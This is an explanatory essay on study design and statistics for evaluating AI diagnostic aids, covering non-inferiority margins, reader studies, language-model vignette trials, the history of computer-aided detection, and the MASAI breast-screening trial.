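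Judging each patient both ways can greatly reduce the number of patients needed. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for this paired design that also uses the expected share of discordant cases, where the two judgements differ. If 13% of cases are discordant, detecting a fall in missed cases from 20% to 15% takes about 400 sick patients in total, compared with about 1,800 in two separate groups.

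The expected share of discordant cases is easy to guess wrongly. Stark and colleagues give the example of a study comparing two kinds of scan for pancreatic cancer, with expected sensitivities of 81% and 90%, and calculate that it needs 74 patients with cancer for 90% power. This assumes that only 9% of the cancers are discordant, the lowest possible figure, which means that the more sensitive scan finds every cancer that the other finds. If the two scans missed cancers independently, about 25% would be discordant and the same formula would give 314 patients. Stark and colleagues propose checking the share of discordant cases partway through a study and adjusting its size, without looking at which test is doing better.

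### Superiority and non-inferiority

Researchers don't always need to show that a machine reduces misses. If it saves radiologists' time, a hospital may want to use it as long as patients are no less safe. But researchers can't conclude that the machine is safe just because a test finds no statistically significant difference.

Suppose a study includes 100 sick patients, and clinicians miss 20 of them unaided and 26 with the machine. They find 8 patients only with the machine and 14 only without it. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.20, so the researchers could truthfully report no significant difference in missed cases. But the confidence interval runs from 3 fewer misses with the machine to 15 more per 100 sick patients, so the study has not ruled out serious harm. Studies with fewer sick patients are more likely to find "no significant difference", whether the machine helps or harms.

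A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the study, researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The null hypothesis is now that the machine is worse by at least that much, and they have to find enough evidence to reject it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft written for trials of medicines, explains how to read both kinds of result from a 95% confidence interval. A treatment is superior if the whole interval lies above zero. It is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above the margin, which is a negative number. With a margin of 5 percentage points on sensitivity, the results could look like this:

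| Confidence interval for the change in sensitivity | Superior | Non-inferior |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +9 points | Yes | Yes |
| −2 to +6 points | No | Yes |
| −4 to −1 points | No | Yes |
| −15 to +3 points | No | No |

The third row shows that a machine can be non-inferior and still be worse. The whole interval lies below zero, so clinicians almost certainly miss more patients with the machine, but the researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of that size. The last row is the study of 100 sick patients.

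Failing a non-inferiority test doesn't show that a machine is worse. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, the machine found a larger share of cancers than the first reader in the most deprived tenth of areas, but it failed the test there because the confidence interval was so wide that it extended below the non-inferiority margin.

A study can show a difference on one outcome but not on another. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women in Germany whose radiologists chose whether to use a program. The cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with the program, with an interval from 5.7% to 30.8%, so the program was superior on detection. The recall rate was 2.5% lower, but the interval ran from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher, which rules out a large rise in recalls but does not show that they fell.

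If researchers lose track of patients or measure outcomes badly, two treatments look more alike than they are. The European Medicines Agency notes that this makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely, but not a false finding of superiority. In a study of decision support, the same thing could happen if follow-up is too short to reveal the missed cases, or if the clinicians mostly ignore the machine. The agency also says that researchers should rarely turn a failed superiority trial into a non-inferiority trial, partly because they would be choosing the margin after seeing the data.

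### How large a loss is acceptable

A margin that sounds small in percentage points can affect many people. Kelly and colleagues set a margin of 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity. The study included 2,001 cancers, so a 5-point drop in sensitivity would mean about 100 more missed cancers. A 5-point drop in specificity among the 113,972 women without cancer would mean about 5,700 more false alarms, enough to double the first reader's total.

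The whole confidence interval had to stay inside these limits, so the machine had to do somewhat better than the limits to pass. Even so, a machine that missed 40 more cancers than the first reader and raised 5,000 more false alarms would probably have passed both tests. Google's program was superior to the first reader on sensitivity.

The practical importance of a given margin also depends on how many cases clinicians already miss. The first reader in that study missed 56% of cancers, so a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity would have increased the number of misses by about a tenth. If clinicians miss only 5% of cases, the same loss would double the number of misses.

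Some researchers set a relative margin instead. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of 275,900 mammograms, required the program's result to be more than 0.9 times the human one. If human sensitivity were 90%, the program could pass with any sensitivity above 81%, and so could miss almost twice as many cancers as the human readers.

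When a trial aims to show that a new treatment is nearly as good as an existing one, the European Medicines Agency expects researchers to justify the margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept. The justification should be clinical, based on knowledge of the disease and of patients' experiences. Researchers should not choose a margin because it makes the trial small enough to carry out, or accept a wider one because they expect the new treatment to have other advantages. Applied to decision support, this would mean that a hope of saving radiologists' time doesn't justify a looser limit on missed cancers. The time saved could still count later, when someone weighs all the benefits and harms.

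Researchers often justify margins poorly or by precedent. Kelly and colleagues defend their 5-point margin as strict compared with earlier breast screening studies. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a 2026 study, uses the same margin for a program that looks for heart attacks. The same loss is probably not acceptable for both diseases, since a missed heart attack can kill within hours.

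*Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy*, a 2019 study that did not involve AI, sets a margin of 10% on sensitivity. Its only stated reason is that a larger fall "was considered unacceptable", which restates what a margin is. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, a 2023 study of cancer of the gullet, allows a loss of 10 points in overall accuracy, all of which could be missed cancers. It also uses a 90% interval, which is narrower than a 95% one and so easier to fit inside the margin.

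The British EDITH trial, which plans to include 660,000 women, has a margin that is easier to defend. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK* (2025), the researchers consulted patient and public representatives and set a limit of 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. They also want to show that screening with the machine finds at least 1 extra cancer per 1,000. Each extra cancer found is itself a recall, so a programme that only just met both targets would raise about one extra false alarm for each extra cancer. That ratio is far stricter than most of those that patients and doctors gave in surveys.

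### When nobody misses a case

A small study may find no missed cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on the harms of treatment, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how many patients they studied. It also gives the rule of three, a quick way to estimate how high the true rate of harm could still be. If no harm occurs among n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3/n.

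If a machine misses a share r of sick patients, the chance that it misses none of n sick patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the highest miss rate that could plausibly produce a perfect record. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. With 300 sick patients it is 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

The sample size for missed cases is the number of sick patients. To show that a machine misses no more than 1% of cases, researchers need 300 sick patients and no misses. In a screening programme where 0.5% of people have the disease, they would have to screen 60,000 people and establish which of them were ill. With one miss, they would need about 470 sick patients, or roughly 95,000 people screened.

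Many perfect results rest on far fewer cases. Cai and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised all 25 urological emergencies in their test each of the three times it was asked. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to about 12% of similar emergencies. Repeating the same cases doesn't lower that figure much, because it gives little information about how the model would handle a different emergency. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If a study of 300 sick patients finds no misses but includes only 15 from an ethnic minority, the machine's miss rate in that minority could be as high as about 20%.

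### Testing several things at once

Each test at the 5% threshold has a 5% chance of giving a significant result when there is no real difference. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A researcher who compares a machine with clinicians in 20 groups of patients will therefore probably find a "significant" difference in at least one of them by chance.

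One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. Kelly and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method for their main results. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with the usual threshold, such as 0.05, divided by the number of tests. They divide by one fewer for each p-value after that and stop at the first that fails. With two tests and p-values of 0.02 and 0.04, the first passes because it is below 0.025, and the second then passes because it is below 0.05. With p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, neither passes, because the first is above 0.025 and the procedure stops there.

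A correction for multiple testing isn't necessary when a machine has to pass every test, because a lucky result on one isn't enough. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a 2025 paper, notes that guidelines recommend counting a study of a diagnostic test as successful only if both sensitivity and specificity are good enough. Requiring both lowers the study's power. Stark and colleagues explain that if each test has a power of 90%, the chance of passing both is 0.9 × 0.9, or about 80%. Researchers also don't need a correction to test for superiority after showing non-inferiority on the same measure, provided they planned that order in advance.

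Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against false claims of a difference, but the stricter thresholds also make it harder to detect a real rise in missed cases among one group of patients. Kelly and colleagues made no correction for their subgroups and treated those results as exploratory. When the machine failed the non-inferiority test in the most deprived tenth of areas, they checked the neighbouring tenths, saw no similar pattern and concluded that the failure was probably due to chance. That conclusion is reasonable, but only a study with more cancers in those areas could confirm it.

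### Changing the threshold after seeing the data

Choosing the threshold that performs best on the test patients is another form of multiple testing. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how much this exaggerates accuracy. The questionnaire gives each person a score, and those above a threshold may have depression. The researchers pooled the data of 44,503 people from 100 studies and treated them as a complete population, so the true accuracy at each threshold was known. They then drew thousands of random samples from it, as if each were a new study, and chose the best-performing threshold in each.

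Choosing the threshold that performed best in each sample overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people. A study of that size would therefore undercount missed cases by about 6 for every 100 people with depression. With 1,000 people, the error shrank to 1.8 points. Specificity stayed within one point of the true value throughout. About 10% of the population had depression, so a sample of 100 contained only about 10 depressed people, and the best threshold was often one that happened to suit those 10. When Levis and colleagues used a threshold fixed in advance, the bias disappeared.

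A hospital may still have good reason to change a threshold, as Kelly and colleagues did during silent running. They reported the weeks before and after the change separately, so the later figures came from women whose results had not influenced the choice. They suggested more tentatively, from the older mammograms, that a higher threshold matched to the readers' specificity might have reduced false alarms while still finding a competitive number of cancers. They had already seen those women's results, so they would need new patients to find out how many cancers that threshold would miss.

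## Experiments on stored cases, with and without the machine

In a reader study, clinicians judge stored cases with and without the machine. This is the quickest way to find out what they will do with its output, which tests of the machine alone can't show. Like those tests, a reader study uses patients whose outcomes researchers already know, so a few weeks of reading can replace years of follow-up.

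### How a reader study works

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises companies on testing software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Researchers first collect cases that are new to the program. They usually include extra patients with the disease, which is called enrichment. If 1% of patients have cancer, a random sample needs 10,000 cases to include 100 cancers, but an enriched set in which half the patients have cancer needs only 200. Ten clinicians who read every case twice would then do 4,000 readings instead of 200,000.

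Researchers may also add unusually difficult cases, such as patients whose bowel polyps are very small. If the machine helps most with difficult cases, adding them makes it look more useful than it would be in practice. The FDA advises against choosing cases according to how well the machine performs on them.

The clinicians should resemble the people who will use the program. A few colleagues from one clinic may not, because they may share the same training and habits. The clinicians practise on separate cases first, and they should not know how many of the test cases show disease, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, a 2014 paper on bowel scans. For each case, the clinician makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and then rates how suspicious the case looks, perhaps from 1 to 100. Researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity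 from the decisions and the AUC from the ratings.

These measures can lead to different conclusions. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 reader study, the machine modestly improved the AUC and shortened reading times, but diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. If a clinician rates a cancer at 80 with the machine and 60 without it, but would recall the patient either way, the AUC may rise even though the machine has prevented no missed case. The FDA recommends the AUC or a similar measure for the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results, so the effect on missed cases is found in the secondary results.

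### Separating the clinicians from the cases

Suppose ten clinicians each read the cases of the same 100 sick patients with and without a machine, and their average sensitivity is 5 percentage points higher with it. The resulting 1,000 pairs of readings are not independent. All ten clinicians will probably miss a tumour that is almost invisible, and a clinician's distrust of the machine affects all 100 of his or her cases. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so it would give too small a p-value here.

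A multi-reader multi-case analysis allows for both kinds of variation, as Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, explain. A common version is the Obuchowski–Rockette method, which the ultrasound study used. The researchers calculate each clinician's sensitivity (or AUC) with and without the machine and subtract one from the other. When every clinician reads every case both ways, the uncertainty in the average change is:

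variance of the average change = s²/R + c

R is the number of clinicians and s² is the variance of their individual changes. The last term, c, is the covariance between two clinicians' changes, which arises because they read the same patients. If the test set contains many tumours that the machine finds easily, every clinician will seem to gain more from the machine. Adding patients reduces this source of error, but adding clinicians doesn't remove it. One way to estimate c is to leave out one patient at a time and measure how much the clinicians' results change together.

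In the example, suppose the ten clinicians' changes have a standard deviation of 6.8 points and c is 2.25. The variance is then 6.8²/10 + 2.25, or about 6.9. Its square root, 2.6, is the standard error, and the 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 2.6. The table compares this analysis with simpler ones of the same invented data, in which the two judgements differ in 13% of the pairs.

| Variation that the analysis allows for | 95% interval for the change in sensitivity |
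|---|---|
| Neither (1,000 independent pairs) | +2.8 to +7.2 points |
| Between patients only | +1.5 to +8.5 points |
| Between clinicians only | +0.8 to +9.2 points |
| Between patients and between clinicians | −0.1 to +10.1 points |

The first three analyses would all show a significant benefit. The second is a reasonable way to test whether the machine helps these ten clinicians, but a hospital wants to know whether the machine will help its own staff with its own patients. Only the last analysis is suited to that question, and its result doesn't rule out that the machine has no effect. With so few clinicians, the full method also replaces 1.96 with a larger number, which widens the interval further.

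Researchers can make up for having few patients by recruiting more clinicians, or for having few clinicians by including more patients, but only up to a point. Obuchowski (2000) found that four clinicians are usually too few when readings vary a lot within and between clinicians. In the example, four clinicians reading 1,000 sick patients would give an interval from −1.0 to +11.0. This is wider than the interval for ten clinicians reading 100, despite requiring four times as many readings. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that calculates how many clinicians and patients a study needs.

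### The order of the readings

In a sequential design, the clinician judges a case unaided, then immediately sees the machine's output and may change the decision. The two judgements are only minutes apart, so the clinician's alertness and standards hardly differ between them. But the aided judgement also benefits from a second look, which might have revealed the disease without the machine. A clinician who knows that help is coming may also be less thorough the first time. Both effects make the machine look more helpful than it is. To discourage careless first judgements, the FDA suggests that researchers withhold the machine's output for a random share of cases, with the clinician learning whether it will be shown only after judging the case unaided.

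In a crossover design, each clinician reads the cases in two separate sessions, with the machine's help on half of them in the first session and on the other half in the second. Anything that makes readings better in one session than the other, such as practice, then affects aided and unaided readings equally. But clinicians' standards can drift between sessions, which makes the result less precise.

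Clinicians may also remember cases from the first session. If they remember what the machine flagged, their unaided readings improve and the machine seems to add less. The FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks between sessions. Li (2026), a study of language models in orthopaedics, repeated the cases on the same day and warns that short-term memory may have affected the results.

The third option is a parallel-group design, in which researchers randomly assign each clinician to work with or without the machine throughout. Nobody judges a case twice, so remembering a case or seeing it a second time can't distort the comparison. However, one group may contain better clinicians by chance, so these studies need more participants.

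### Written cases and language models

Researchers often test language models with vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient's history, examination and test results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a parallel-group trial with 50 US doctors in late 2023. All could use ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, a leading model at the time. They had an hour to complete up to six cases. The cases came from real patients, but nobody had published them, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

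The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8. Sánchez points out that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors working without it, but the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30 points) and the model's result came from only three attempts at the same six cases. Still, the comparison suggests that the doctors who used GPT-4 gained little from a tool that did better than they did. They may not have known how to get good answers from it, since they received no training, while Goh and colleagues had refined their own instructions to the model. The doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions. The trial did not test either explanation.

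Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with doctors. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then generated a comparison showing where the two assessments disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the model's assessment either before or after giving their own.

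Doctors averaged 85% when the machine's opinion came first, 82% when it came second and 75% without it. The machine alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of doctors who used it. The improvement over unaided doctors was 9.9 points with the machine first (interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points with it second (4.0 to 9.6). The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably.

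The 75% is the average score for the first answers of the doctors in the machine-second group, before they saw the model's assessment, and not the score of a separate group. The comparison of 82% with 75% therefore has the weaknesses of a sequential design. But carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the gain, because the unaided doctors in the earlier trial scored almost the same on these cases.

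The machine's second opinion was also less independent than the researchers intended. Doctors in that group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, although the model had instructions to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. A model that copies the doctor's list is less likely to suggest a disease the doctor has overlooked.

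Using the machine sometimes made answers worse. In the machine-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues attribute the overall gain to the collaborative design. They may be right, but none of their doctors used an ordinary chatbot for comparison, and more of them had experience with AI than the doctors in the earlier trial.

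#### A certified model in rheumatology

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model certified for medical use in the European Union since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients with rare inflammatory diseases, using either the model or their usual resources. About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

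The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with the model and 35.0% without it. Their top three included the correct diagnosis in 49.2% of cases with the model and 39.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone had the correct diagnosis as its first choice in 33.3% of cases and among its top three in 47.6%. Doctors using the model took 94 seconds per case on average, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

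The trial also shows that a sequential comparison can mislead. The doctors in the model's group were right in 22% of cases before they used the model. A study of that group alone would have reported a gain of 11 percentage points, but the doctors with their usual resources did at least as well.

The average confidence of the model's users also rose, from 39% to 57%, and was far above their accuracy both times. Overconfidence could cause harm in practice, because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has less reason to order the test that would correct it. The researchers saw signs that doctors relied too heavily on the model, a problem that other experiments study by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

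| Trial | Measure | Clinician-only | Combined | Machine-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Median score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Average score | 75% | 85% (machine first), 82% (machine second) | 87% |
| ALLIANCE | First diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Other trials have had better results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five vignettes. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone, but took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for unaided students.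 The benefit seems to depend on the task, the users and how they work with the model. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its scores are little evidence of how accurate current models are.

### Why results can change in the clinic

A score for diagnostic reasoning is a poor measure of missed cases. Goh and Everett and their colleagues marked each case out of 19, with 2 points for the final diagnosis, 2 for the next steps, and 15 for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. A doctor could miss the disease and still score 17 out of 19, or 89%, which is above the average for aided doctors in either trial. Another doctor could name the disease, choose the right next steps and list three plausible diagnoses, but leave out the evidence and score only 37%.

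The result is much less certain for final diagnoses alone. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the odds of a more accurate final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.8. Doctors using GPT-4 might therefore have missed considerably fewer diagnoses than those without it, or somewhat more.

Enrichment changes how clinicians behave. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

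The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory, 27% compared with 20%, although that difference could be due to chance. This pattern suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see. The experiment can't prove that prevalence was the cause, because the radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were a test. Whatever the cause, a machine has fewer misses to prevent in a study where unaided clinicians miss 12% of cancers than in a clinic where they miss 30%.

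Enrichment may also make a machine seem more trustworthy. In the running example, only about 8% of the machine's alarms are correct, but 90% would be if half the patients were ill. Clinicians might reasonably learn to follow the alarms in a reader study but dismiss them in a screening clinic.

Mistakes in a reader study don't affect patients, so clinicians may take more or less care than they would in practice. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, showed that beliefs about responsibility can affect accuracy. They gave four groups of 24 Chinese doctors the same ten vignettes and advice from GPT-5.2, but varied what each group was told about who was responsible for errors. Doctors told nothing about responsibility were right 59% of the time. Those told they shared it equally with the AI's developers were right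 50% of the time, though that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was 72% among doctors whom the system reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI.

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no difference to accuracy, which was 60%, so the timing of the reminder may matter more than the amount of responsibility. The experiment was a simulation, and the reminders might lose their effect after months of daily use. But if a few sentences on a screen can change accuracy this much, the prospect of harming a real patient could change it too.

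### The warning from computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection came into wide use in US breast screening before researchers had measured its effect in practice. The FDA approved the first such program for mammography in 1998. These programs marked suspicious spots on the image for the radiologist to check. On stored mammograms, they marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for their use in 2002, and within a few years radiologists were reading most US screening mammograms with one.

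Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had adopted a computer-aided detection program. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a change that could be due to chance. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

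The fall in specificity means about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 mammograms. Even if the rise in sensitivity was real, each extra cancer found would have come with roughly 150 extra false alarms. Patients in the survey on bowel cancer scans accepted trade-offs in that range, but the study could not establish that radiologists found any extra cancers.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covers 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without a detection program, although some people had hoped that newer programs, digital images and more practice would improve their results. Sensitivity was 85.3% with a program and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%.

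Radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without the program had about half the odds of finding a cancer that was present when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Some of them may have relied on the program and looked less carefully at areas it had not marked. Neither study assigned the programs at random, so differences between the facilities or the women could have affected the results. But the two studies together covered more than a million mammograms, and their results make it unlikely that these programs prevented many missed cancers in routine use.

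Programs based on modern machine learning have done clearly better. Google's program alone found more cancers than the first reader in British screening. In the German mammography study, radiologists who used a modern program found more cancers without recalling noticeably more women, whereas older programs had increased recalls without clearly increasing the number of cancers found. Because the German radiologists chose when to use the program, some of the difference may come from which radiologists used it and for which women.

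## Randomised trials on patients

The German radiologists chose when to use the program, whereas a randomised trial assigns its use by chance. If the trial is large enough, the patients assessed with the program and those assessed without it will be similar in age, illness and other respects, including those nobody recorded. A difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance is then an effect of the program. Trials also take place during normal care, so clinicians see disease as rarely as usual and know that a miss could harm someone.

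Randomisation also helps researchers study missed cases. Two large groups formed by chance should contain about the same number of sick people, so if clinicians find more disease in one group, they probably missed more in the other, even if nobody learns which patients they missed. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used a detection program and in 40.4% when they did not. This suggests that they missed more adenomas without the program, although no patient had a second examination.

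### Patients, clinicians or clinics

The simplest method is to randomise patients. This works well in mammography because women have gone home before anyone reads their images, and the same radiologists can read some examinations with the machine and others without it.

Randomising patients works less well when clinicians learn from the machine. A doctor who sees a useful warning about one patient may remember it when treating a control patient. This effect, called contamination, makes the two groups more alike, which can hide a benefit or a harm.

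Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising clinicians, so that each one always works with the machine or always without it. Colleagues may still talk to each other, so some researchers randomise whole clinics or hospitals. In a stepped-wedge trial, all the hospitals start without the machine and switch to it one after another, in random order. Researchers then have to separate the machine's effect from the effects of anything else that changed over the same months. Sánchez mentions such a trial in four stroke centres.

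Clinicians can't be blinded to whether they are using the machine, but patients and the people who assess their outcomes often can be. Blinding the assessors is especially important when the outcome is a matter of opinion, such as whether a doctor should have made a diagnosis sooner.

### The cost of randomising clinicians

If researchers randomise clinicians, they need more patients. One clinician may be better than another at spotting pneumonia, so the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician tend to be alike. Each additional patient of that clinician therefore adds less information than a patient of someone new. The intraclass correlation measures this likeness. It is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. The design effect is the number by which researchers must multiply their sample size to make up for it:

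design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, which was about 94 in a recent Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians. Even a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients as one that randomises patients individually. The table shows how much information these 9,691 patients would provide under each method, assuming a correlation of 0.01 within clinicians and within clinics.

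| Who or what is randomised | Number randomised | Patients for each | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,691 | 1 | 1 | 9,691 |
| Clinicians | 103 | 94 | 1.93 | about 5,000 |
| Clinics | 16 | 606 | 7.05 | about 1,400 |

Randomising clinics would prevent most contamination but lose most of the sample's statistical information. Recruiting more patients for each clinician helps only up to a limit. With 103 clinicians and a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of patients would provide no more information than 10,300 independent patients (103/0.01). As in a reader study, an analysis that ignores the correlation gives p-values that are too small.

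### MASAI

MASAI is the largest completed randomised trial of a machine in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways, and later excluded 19 of the women.

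In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without the machine. In the other group, a commercial program, Transpara, first scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist then read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a woman would notice no difference during her visit, but the radiologists knew when they were using the program.

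For most women, then, the trial compared one radiologist and a machine with two radiologists. It can't show how much of any difference came from the scores and how much from the marks. The numbers of cancers found at screening in this table follow from the published rates:

| | With the machine | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | about 53,000 | about 53,000 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | about 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
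| Interval cancers within two years | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether women would have more interval cancers if a machine replaced many of the second readings. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, which meant ruling out a rate more than 1.2 times that of the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the machine met the non-inferiority criterion. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

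The trial passed narrowly, since by a standard approximation two or three more interval cancers in the machine group would have pushed the upper confidence limit above 1.2. The result is still useful to a screening programme, because an 18% rise would mean only about 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women screened.

#### The "12% reduction"

The machine group had 82 interval cancers, 12% fewer than the control group's 93. Some reports treated this as an established benefit. AusDoc ran the headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement.

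The trial did not show that the machine reduces interval cancers. The best estimate is a 12% fall, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise (p = 0.41).

Interval cancers are so rare that even MASAI's 106,000 women were too few to establish whether a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 was real. By the sample-size formula for two separate groups, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. If the true fall was 12%, MASAI had only about a 13% chance of a significant result. It could reliably have detected only a fall of more than a third.

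The interval cancers in the machine group also seemed less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 against 89), fewer were larger than two centimetres or more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer were of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. Even the largest gap, in the aggressive subtypes, could easily be due to chance (p-value about 0.11).

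*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, notes that the 12% fall was not significant but argues that the results confirm the machine's role in the future of screening. There is a good case for that conclusion, but it depends on the radiologists' time saved and the extra cancers found at screening. The second is well established, since the detection rate was 29% higher with the machine (confidence interval 9% to 51%).

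#### Why sensitivity rose

Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with the machine, a significant difference (p = 0.031). Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if interval cancers don't fall. The higher sensitivity therefore doesn't by itself prove that the machine group had fewer missed cancers.

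With the machine, sensitivity was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. If the machine group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%, and more than two-thirds of the improvement over the control group would remain.

The groups also differed in their total number of known cancers, with about 420 in the machine group and 355 in the control group. Because patients were assigned at random, the two groups probably had similar numbers of tumours at the start. Most of the 65 extra cancers therefore probably had counterparts in the control group that went undetected and caused no symptoms for two years. If the control group also had 420 cancers, its radiologists found only 62% of them, rather than the published 73.8%.

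How much this matters depends on how many of those hidden tumours would have grown and become harder to treat, and how many were overdiagnosed. According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The European position paper describes this as a sign of real benefit, but one would expect small tumours whether or not they were overdiagnosed.

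The next round of screening would provide better evidence. If the machine only brought diagnoses forward, radiologists should find fewer cancers in its group next time. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

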